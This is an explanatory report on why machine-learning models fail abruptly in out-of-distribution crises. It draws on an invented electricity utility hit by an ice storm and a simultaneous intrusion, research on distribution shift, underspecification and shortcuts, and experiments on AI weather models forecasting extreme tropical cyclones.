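# Brittleness of Machine-Learning Models in Out-of-Distribution Crises

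## What is an out-of-distribution crisis, and what makes a model brittle?

Machine learning is a way of building prediction software. Engineers fit a mathematical model to records of past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. The range and frequency of conditions in those records form the model's training distribution. Conditions are out-of-distribution if the records lack them or include them so rarely that the model learned little about them. An out-of-distribution crisis is an emergency that creates such conditions, so people need good predictions just when the model has the least basis for them. Brittleness is one way a model can fail in such a crisis. A brittle model's performance drops suddenly and far once conditions pass some limit.

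A hypothetical electricity utility supplies 400,000 homes in a region with cold winters. One model forecasts demand for each hour of the next day, and dispatchers use the forecast to decide how many power stations to keep running. Another model checks thousands of substation readings and flags those that look abnormal. One night in January, an ice storm brings down lines and leaves 80,000 homes without power. The same night, an intruder falsifies some of the substation readings so that damaged equipment appears healthy. Other readings stop arriving. The dispatchers must decide how far to trust the forecast and the flags.

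### Training and held-out testing

The utility's engineers built the forecasting model from ten years of hourly records. Each record pairs the inputs for one hour (temperature, time of day, day of the week, demand on the day before) with the demand that followed. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its prediction errors for those hours as small as possible. A model with enough adjustable numbers could achieve this by storing the records, including their noise. The engineers therefore train on only some of the hours and measure the average error on the rest, a routine step called validation. Suppose that error is 2%.

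That 2% holds for next winter only if next winter's hours resemble the recorded ones. Let *x* be the inputs, *y* the outcome, *P(x, y)* the frequency of each pairing in the training distribution, and *Q(x, y)* its frequency when the model is in use. The held-out test estimates the model's average error under *P*, and the estimate also applies in use if *Q* equals *P*. Any difference between them is a distribution shift, and then the test result alone doesn't limit how large the error can be. Small shifts happen all the time, as families buy heat pumps and factories close, and most of them probably make a forecast only slightly less accurate, but a crisis can change *Q* greatly in one night.

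Texas went through something like this in February 2021. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) puts the state's typical winter peak in electricity demand at 57 gigawatts and an extreme one at 67. Record cold drove the actual peak to 69, so any planner's table or machine-learning model fitted to earlier winters was working outside the range of its data.

### How the storm changes the data

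A shift can change the inputs, how often each outcome occurs, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The invented storm changes all three.

Very cold air follows the ice, and the temperature falls to −21 °C. The coldest hour in the utility's records was −14 °C. The inputs have changed, but the relation between cold and demand has not, because people heat their homes at −21 °C for the same reason as at −14 °C. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs, *P(x)*, changes, while the frequency of each outcome given the inputs, *P(y | x)*, stays the same. However, the model learned that relation only down to −14 °C, so any forecast for colder temperatures is extrapolation.

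For the model that checks sensor readings, the outcome is whether a reading is faulty, and the storm makes faults far more common. If faulty and healthy readings each look as they did before, this is label shift: *P(y)* changes and *P(x | y)* stays the same. Suppose the model flags 90% of faulty readings and, by mistake, 1% of healthy ones. In an ordinary week, 1 reading in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 readings, the model flags 90 faulty ones and 999 healthy ones, so about eleven flags in twelve are false alarms, and dispatchers learn to dismiss them. During the storm, 1 reading in 5 is faulty. With the same error rates, the model now flags 18,000 faulty readings and 800 healthy ones, so a dispatcher who still dismisses flags is nearly always wrong. The share of unflagged readings that are faulty also rises, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 41.

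The broken power lines cause what statisticians call concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The region has always drawn about 1,500 megawatts on a weekday evening at −10 °C, but when a fifth of its homes lose power, it draws closer to 1,200 at the same hour and temperature. The model has no input that records which lines are down, so it would overestimate demand even with a perfect weather forecast.

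Real conditions mix these kinds. The cold pushes demand above anything in the records while the broken lines pull it down, so a forecast can be nearly right only because the two effects offset each other. The calculation about flags assumed that faulty readings look the way they did in training, but the intruder falsified readings to look healthy. The model will therefore catch fewer than 90% of the faults, and the estimate of 1 in 41 is too optimistic.

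### Compound disruptions

The storm and the intrusion together are a compound disruption: two or more disruptions that overlap in time and affect the same system. Climate scientists have worked out a vocabulary for such overlaps in weather. Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound climate and weather events*, define a compound event as a combination of drivers or hazards that adds to the risk for society or the environment, and they distinguish four types:

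- **Preconditioned:** an existing state makes a hazard worse, as when heavy rain falls on snow-covered ground and causes a flood.
- **Multivariate:** several drivers or hazards act together, as when heavy rain fills a river while a storm surge raises the sea at its mouth.
- **Temporally compounding:** hazards follow one another in the same place, as when repeated heavy rain over a few weeks floods Lake Maggiore.
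- **Spatially compounding:** hazards in connected places add up, as when El Niño brings drought to North America, Brazil and South Africa and maize harvests fail in all of them.

*A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* gives its types soft boundaries because some events fit more than one. For example, an ice storm is multivariate because ice and wind load power lines together. It is also preconditioned if weeks of rain have already loosened the roots of the trees beside the lines.

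Weather hazards coincide by chance or because they are physically linked, but an attacker can deliberately time a cyberattack to coincide with a storm. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) uses the term "Compound Cyber-Physical Threats" for attacks on infrastructure immediately before, during or shortly after extreme weather. American emergency planners have already run drills for this combination.

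An attacker who chooses when to strike can make a rare combination of events much more likely. Suppose the utility has two days of severe ice a year and one day of attack a decade. If the two are independent, an attack lands on an ice day about once in 1,800 years, and an engineer could reasonably leave the combination out of the plans. If the attacker waits for ice, the two coincide once a decade. An engineer can't tell from past records which figure applies, because it depends on the attacker's intentions.

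The attacker can also corrupt the data operators use to detect the damage. Unlike a storm, which breaks sensors regardless of what they measure, an intruder can falsify the most important readings. When Avraam and colleagues simulated an attack on New York's grid, adding false measurements left more demand unserved than the attack alone. They assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network and perfect timing, so the scenario is a worst case and a poor guide to a typical attack.

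A model may be unable to identify the origin of a bad reading. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, classifies disturbances separately by origin and by effect. The effects are wrong values, wrong timing, and a mismatch between the software's representation of the plant and the plant itself. Disturbances with different origins can have the same effect. Ice on a sensor and deliberate falsification both produce wrong values, just as accidental damage to a cable and sabotage both cut off the readings. The origin matters later because an intruder, unlike ice, may adapt to the utility's countermeasures.

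CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, describes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during a spell of low temperatures and snowstorms. They hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The plant kept supplying heat. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. The farms kept generating, but their substations lost contact with the distribution operator, which could no longer control them remotely. Unless its engineers had planned for missing readings, a program that added up the farms' readings would have counted working farms as producing nothing.

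### Brittleness

Every forecast misses by something, and a miss of 2% on a mild Tuesday is ordinary error. What matters in a crisis is how the error grows as conditions leave the training distribution. These invented figures show the average error of two forecasting models at falling temperatures:

| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 2.5% | 2% |
| −7 °C | 3% | 2% |
| −14 °C | 4% | 3% |
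| −21 °C | 6% | 35% |

Model A's performance declines gradually, whereas Model B is brittle. Model B performs better down to −14 °C, the lowest recorded temperature, so engineers who tested only on recorded hours would choose it.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) starts from the premise that every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so it can handle only a limited range of disturbances, called its envelope. The boundary zone at the edge of the envelope may be sharp or blurred, may move, and may not be where the system's owners believe it is. A brittle system collapses as events push it across this zone. Woods calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, which is the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources and new ways of working, as an emergency department does when it reorganises itself after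 a mass casualty event.

On this account, a system nears collapse through saturation, when current demands have used up its capacity to respond. Suppose the utility has 40 repair crews and 38 are out. Customers may notice nothing wrong because every fault so far has a crew, but a third new fault would have none. Performance up to that point gives little warning, so Woods would have managers track remaining capacity as well as results.

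A trained model has no such reserve. Its parameters stay fixed unless engineers retrain it, so the people around it have to adapt instead. Woods reports in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that systems have repeatedly been found to be more brittle as designed than their owners realise, yet they fail less often than that would suggest because people adapt to fill the gaps. If this is right, a utility's good record with a forecasting model may owe much to dispatchers who quietly correct its forecasts.

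Woods also rejects the hope that the next advance in AI will eliminate brittle limits, and names the Texas energy collapse as a recent example of brittle failure. The argument from finite resources shows that some limit will always exist, but not where it lies, and a better model might move it beyond any storm the utility is likely to meet. The argument also does not show that a particular model will collapse at its limit rather than merely decline. Woods's evidence comes largely from case studies of people at work, in places such as hospitals and NASA. How a machine-learning model's performance declines has to be measured.

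### Silent failure and abstention

The harm a wrong forecast does depends partly on whether it looks doubtful. A silent failure is a wrong output given with normal confidence and no warning. On the evening after the storm, for example, the model forecasts demand of 1,800 megawatts, plus or minus 50, and nothing on the screen marks the figure as doubtful. The dispatchers act on it and start power stations they do not need, because actual demand is only 1,450 megawatts.

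The model can instead abstain, which means it returns no figure and the decision passes to a fallback. Here the fallback is a dispatcher, who takes the demand from the last comparable evening and scales it by the share of homes still connected. The estimate will be rough, but the dispatcher knows this and can hold more generation in reserve.

A model can also abstain too often. If it gave no answer on every cold evening, it would never mislead anyone but would be of little use. It has to abstain when it would otherwise be badly wrong, which requires some signal that conditions are unfamiliar. A temperature of −21 °C could supply that signal, since a simple check against the records would catch it. The falsified readings are harder to detect because they fall inside the normal range and so pass the same check.

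### Machine learning in infrastructure in 2026

Both models in the example advise people, as do most of the machine-learning systems that grid operators use, according to the available accounts. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, used only a few machine-learning tools in August 2025. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast the charge left in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. The main forecast averages several models, and a separate deep-learning model produces another forecast for some extreme weather, which suggests that ERCOT does not expect one method to work in all conditions. ERCOT was still developing a tool to find errors in market prices, and it describes most other uses, including decision support for operators in emergencies, as possibilities.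 It also calls much of its data incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

The situation in autumn 2026 is similar, though interest has grown. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that inconsistent or unauditable outputs limit wider use. In October, the grid operator PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its work, where experts discussed what such applications could look like, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a further push by the US Department of Energy, whose Genesis Mission funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

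With direct control, no dispatcher stands between the model's output and the equipment. This kind of control is part of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run substations, pumps and valves. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners have issued joint guidance on using AI in these systems. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* notes that some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or holding equipment in a known safe state. Its examples for whole sites are mostly advisory, such as predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators. The examples include both established and potential uses, so they do not show how common direct control or advisory use is.

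The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems. In the invented utility, a bad forecast has to get past a dispatcher, who can see the ice outside. A controller that balances loads using the same falsified readings would act on them immediately.

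## Why do models trained on ordinary conditions fail in unfamiliar ones?

A model's predictions follow its training data in familiar conditions. The data no longer show which prediction is right when conditions are unfamiliar, so the predictions then depend largely on the type of model and on chance details of its training.

### Training minimises an average

Training a model usually means minimising a quantity that statisticians call the empirical risk:

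R̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

*N* is the number of records, *xᵢ* stands for the inputs in record *i*, and *yᵢ* is the outcome that followed. *θ* stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, and *f(xᵢ; θ)* is the prediction it makes with them. The loss function *ℓ* turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty, such as their squared difference. The empirical risk is the average penalty over the records, and training searches for the *θ* that minimizes it.

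Engineers want a model with low expected risk, which is the average penalty over all the cases it will handle. A held-out test estimates this risk reliably only while conditions stay the same.

Rare conditions have little effect on a model's average error. Suppose 88 of the 87,600 hours in the invented utility's ten years of records were colder than −12 °C. If the forecasting model missed by 30% in each of those hours instead of 3%, its average error would rise from 2% to about 2.03%. A squared penalty gives large misses more weight, but it also tends to make a model's predictions less extreme. The records contain no hours at −21 °C, so two settings of *θ* whose forecasts differ by 600 megawatts at that temperature can have exactly the same empirical risk. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the definition of empirical risk, which includes only in-distribution examples,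 so minimising it leaves performance elsewhere undetermined.

### Many models fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. Underspecification becomes a problem if those models behave differently when conditions change.

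The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Let *β* be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and *D* the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people, *I*, grows according to dI/dt = (β − 1/D) I. Early case counts therefore determine *β* − 1/*D* but not *β* or *D* separately. *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such models to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the fitting program's starting value for *D*.

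They then looked for the same effect in deep learning. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs with the same code, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On held-out photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger model with more training data, which they fine-tuned 30 times, did much better on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its standard deviation rose from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on low-contrast ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the corrupted images.

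These figures also limit how much underspecification can explain. All 50 networks lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images, and the shared fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between seeds. But changing the seed samples only a few of the models that would fit the data, so the experiment probably understates how much such models can differ.

The effect also appeared in a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for images from the fifth.

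Models that differ only in their random seed can perform almost equally on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of clean recordings, using six seeds. The share of words the model got wrong varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech. The seed with the best score on familiar speech had the worst on Common Voice. Seeds also varied in how unequally the model performed across groups of speakers. This variation mostly shrank when the researchers extended the training data to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings. However, it had grown when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, so more data of the same kind may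 not be enough.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a gap of 83% between the best and worst of ten seeds in how often one can prove that tiny changes to an input leave a model's answer unchanged. This is quite different from measuring how a model performs in a crisis such as an ice storm.

The evidence on underspecification is mixed. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, accuracy varied from run to run only slightly more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, with average standard deviations of 2.6% and 2.0%, excluding two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups. *WILDS* suggests that this may be because the benchmark supplies training data from several sources for each task and a separate out-of-distribution set for choosing among models. If so, underspecification is partly a result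 of how engineers collect data and select models.

Underspecification also complicates purchasing. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulates comparisons between medical-imaging models and finds that variation between seeds means stronger evidence is needed to call one model better. A utility that compares two vendors' forecasts, each from a single training run, could likewise mistake a lucky seed for a better product.

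### Shortcuts

Some patterns in the training data have no lasting connection with the outcome. A model that relies on such a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer well in the training images. Ink would not help in a clinic that used the classifier before any doctor had marked the skin.

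The invented utility could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the model that checks sensor readings also uses whether a repair order is open at the substation. Technicians open an order when they suspect a fault, so in ten years of records this input predicts faults very well. On the night of the storm, nobody has time to open repair orders, so the model treats hundreds of damaged sensors as healthy. It would do so even without an intruder.

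In both cases the shortcut is informative about the training data, so a model that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test. More records from the same source would only strengthen the pattern. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this conflict from cases where a sound pattern and a shortcut fit equally well, and small details of training determine which one the model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar account, in which many models pass the usual test but only some solve the intended problem.

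Researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The models differed much more in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so heavy reliance on the stereotype was not an inevitable result of the architecture or the data.

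Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on unfamiliar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this relation can reverse when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Grid records are noisy, so a utility cannot assume that the usual pattern holds.

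### How different models extrapolate

An invented example shows how much the type of model matters. A small town has records only for temperatures from 15 to 30 °C, when electricity demand rises with air conditioning. Within that range, demand is 40 + 2*T* megawatts, where *T* is the temperature in °C. On a night at −10 °C, the formula gives 20 megawatts, but true demand is 90 because people are heating their homes with electricity.

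| What the model does outside its data | Forecast at −10 °C | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the straight line | 20 | −70 |
| Holds the last value, as a decision tree does | 70 | −20 |
| Returns to the average of its training data | 85 | −5 |

A model could show any of the three behaviours and still fit almost perfectly between 15 and 30 °C. The last row assumes that the recorded temperatures were evenly spread, and its small error is luck. If ice cut off power to 60% of the town that same night, demand would be 36 megawatts, and the straight line would be closest and the average furthest away.

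Outside the range of their training data, many neural networks' predictions tend to continue in a straight line. The networks' most common building block, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of an idealised two-layer network of infinite width approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, with the remaining difference shrinking in proportion to one over the distance. In tests on ordinary networks of various sizes, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions just outside the training range.

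Networks of this kind therefore fail on most curved relations, including squares and square roots, but they can succeed on linear ones. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the idealised network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. A spurious correlation can break this condition by leaving some combinations out of the data. For example, if every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the data do not extend in the direction of camels on grass.

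Better knowledge of the task can extend the range of conditions a model handles. Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which operate on graphs (sets of connected points). They found that these networks could find shortest paths in graphs unlike those in training if the designers built in the right non-linear step. In the town, an engineer who knows about heating could add an input for the number of degrees below 15 °C. But that input is zero in every summer record, so the model could not learn from those records how much demand each degree adds. That number would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps a neighbouring town's winter records.

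A decision tree, by contrast, divides the records into groups by questions such as "is it colder than 17 °C?" and predicts the average outcome in each group. At −10 °C, it predicts the coldest group's average, which is close to 70 megawatts. A random forest, which averages many trees, does much the same. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes its extrapolated values as close to those of the nearest training samples. Designers can work around this by using the trees to supply the parameters of a separate forecasting model, which can produce values beyond the training range, as in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024).

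When images or text become less familiar, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant answer, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report this tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, having trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They traced it to the networks' later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so that fixed internal constants dominate the output. The finding is consistent with the straight-line result, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, because the brightness of a pixel stays within a fixed range. It counts against the idea that networks always become erratic outside their data. There were exceptions, including inputs that an attacker had designed to mislead, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet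 characterise exactly when the drift occurs.

Newer models for tables of numbers have not removed the problem. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. During training, it predicted the values of randomly hidden rows, which usually lay within the range of the visible ones. When TabPFN forecasts a time series, its predictions stay within or near the range of values already observed, a limitation that *From Tables to Time* (2025) attributes to this training procedure. *TabularMath* (2026) tests a later version on tables that follow exact mathematical rules. Giving it more rows raised its accuracy within the training range from 16% to 62%, but outside the range only from 3% to about 8%. These scores count only exact answers, but many of the wrong answers followed the true values fairly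 closely, and such near misses would matter much less to a forecaster. PySR, a program that searches for a formula instead, solved most of the same families of problems.

### When the relation itself changes

In the town, the rule linking cold to demand already existed but was missing from the records. A crisis can also change the rule. Broken lines do this, as in the first storm, and operators may do it deliberately. When demand is about to exceed supply, they shed load, cutting off some districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

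Suppose the utility in the ice storm can supply 1,600 megawatts. Until demand reaches that limit, the grid delivers more power as the weather gets colder. Beyond it, operators cut power to some customers, and deliveries stay at 1,600 megawatts however cold it gets. If the cold then disables power stations, deliveries fall with the temperature, the reverse of the relation the model learned from ten winters. Retraining could make the model worse, because the meters record what the grid delivered, not what customers wanted. If engineers add that night's records without marking the cuts, they will train the model to predict low demand in severe cold.

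Adding the share of homes with power as an input would help little, because that share is always close to 100% in ordinary years and the data therefore contain almost no information about its effect. The town's heating posed the same problem. Here the engineers can at least write the rule in by hand, scaling the forecast as the dispatcher did.

How badly a model fails should depend on which relation between input and outcome breaks. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for language models, distorts one such relation in the training sample and predicts more harm when the input is highly informative or the distortion is large. Temperature is probably one of the most informative inputs to a demand forecast, so a change in its relation to demand should be especially harmful.

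### A bound on the error

Theory does offer a limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a reading is faulty. In its simplest form it is:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here *h* is the model, *εₛ(h)* is its error rate in the source domain (the training conditions), and *εₜ(h)* is its error rate in the target domain (the new conditions).

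The divergence *d(S, T)* measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models can differ between the training conditions and the new ones. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of models in the family that training searches, so it lies between 0 and 1. The divergence is large if two models agree on the training data but often disagree elsewhere, which connects the bound with underspecification. In the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. These pairs alone give a difference of 26 points, although the theorem as stated covers only models that choose between two possible answers.

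The last term, *λ*, is the smallest total error that any single model in the family could achieve across both domains. It is large when no single model predicts well in both, for example because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

The proof compares *h* with that best joint model. In the new conditions, the error of *h* is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the training conditions by at most half the divergence. In the training conditions, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

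In an ordinary week, the utility's fault detector is wrong about 1% of the time. Suppose *λ* is 2%. After a mild shift with a half-divergence of 5%, the bound limits the detector's error to 8%, which is useful. If the storm raises the half-divergence to 90%, the limit becomes 93%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The detector might still work well in the storm, but the bound no longer rules out a very high error rate.

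The utility also can't calculate these numbers in advance. To estimate the divergence, it needs readings from the storm, which are available only once the storm has begun. To estimate *λ*, it would also need to know which of those readings are faulty. The formula adds a further margin for sampling error. For a very simple family of models, with a complexity (VC dimension) of 10, this margin is about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with 100,000 readings from each domain.

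A better training method would not solve this problem. A second town could have the same summer records as the first but use gas heating, so that its demand at −10 °C is 45 megawatts instead of 90. Any method trained only on the summer records must give both towns the same forecast, which will be wrong by at least 22.5 megawatts for at least one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general result that no method that learns only from source data, here the summer records, can guarantee low error on both of two such targets.

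### From mild shifts to strong ones

An engineer could try to get around this by testing a model in moderately bad conditions and assuming that, if it does well, it will also cope with worse ones. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added visual noise to images of handwritten digits at ten levels of strength, then trained networks on clean images and those with the weakest noise. They used ordinary training, which minimises empirical risk, and more than 20 methods designed to withstand shifts in the data. For each method, they picked the networks that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6. Random guessing would score about 10%.

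| Training method and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| VREx, ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

On ResNet-50, spectral decoupling and ordinary training looked equally good at level 4 but were more than 20 points apart at level 6. VREx, another method meant to improve robustness, lost half its accuracy in a single step on ResNet-50 but held up better than ordinary training on the small network.

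Models may fail in unfamiliar conditions because they rely on details that those conditions destroy. In a comparison of two networks, the one from ordinary training relied on small local details of each digit, which noise easily destroys, whereas a more robust one relied more on the overall shape. Li and colleagues conclude that a model fails abruptly when noise breaks the correlation it depends on, and that the breaking point varies with the task and the type of shift.

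Training on severe conditions did not reliably protect against milder ones. It did for noise, but networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones. Large-scale pre-training was not a dependable safeguard either. OpenAI trained CLIP, an image model, on a vast collection of captioned pictures. CLIP matched networks trained from scratch when tested on clean digits, but one version fell behind by more than 40% at the weakest level of noise. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. Pre-trained models did much better than the others on strongly rotated digits, and strong rotation is more common in pictures.

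Other shifts do less sudden damage. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on generated pictures with 14 types of shift, each at five levels of severity. Under some shifts, the ranking of the classifiers changed with severity. For example, one classifier went from best in its group to worst as pictures took on the style of a painting. Failures increased gradually as snow thickened, but when pictures turned into cartoons, most failures occurred at about the same level of severity. The pattern also depended on the model. As the painting style grew stronger, one network's failures rose steadily while another's jumped at a single level.

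## Can a model predict events more extreme than its training data?

AI weather models can predict some events that break every local record in their training data. But they failed to predict a class of violent storms when researchers removed all such storms from the training data. Weather is a good test case for this question because forecasts can be checked within days, and decades of records show how extreme the training data were.

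Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate its future from the equations of motion. Most AI weather models contain no such equations and instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, typically six, then repeat that step to forecast several days ahead. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. AI models have done very well on average scores, but extreme events have little weight in those averages. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES, on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 papers by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026).

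### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They then tested it on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above, and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5.

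| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the data, but no strong storms | About the same as with full data |
| No strong storms | All data with Category 3–5 storms, also 25% | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Data with strong storms in that basin | Partly successful in that basin |
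| None in the North Atlantic | Data with strong storms in that basin | Partly successful in that basin |

For each selection, they trained five networks from different random starting values and ran each from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, which gave 255 forecasts per storm.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. When the model was trained on the full data, or with data removed at random, almost all the forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. This is a silent failure, because people would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm with no sign in the forecast that it was wrong.

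When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts later, from storms already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model weakened the storms towards strengths found in that data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The random removal rules out the 25% reduction in data as the cause of the model's failure. Physical consistency does not explain the difference either. Wind and pressure near the centre of a real cyclone balance each other closely, and the forecasts broke this balance about equally whether or not the training data included strong storms.

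The failure did not show in average scores. The model trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds are not rare.

Checking the range of the data would also have missed the problem, because the reduced data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. Low pressure therefore comes with different winds in each kind of storm, and examples of one kind did not help the model predict the other.

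Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of event. They chose the model partly because training it takes little compute. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way. That is plausible, but nobody has repeated the experiment on the strongest current models.

### Learning from other regions

The model did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. When the researchers removed only the strong Western Pacific storms from the training data, the model correctly forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as with the full data. Removing only the strong North Atlantic storms gave a similar result. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly encode location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

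A similar explanation probably applies to a well-known success, the AI forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The most in that box during the training years was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. A third AI model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

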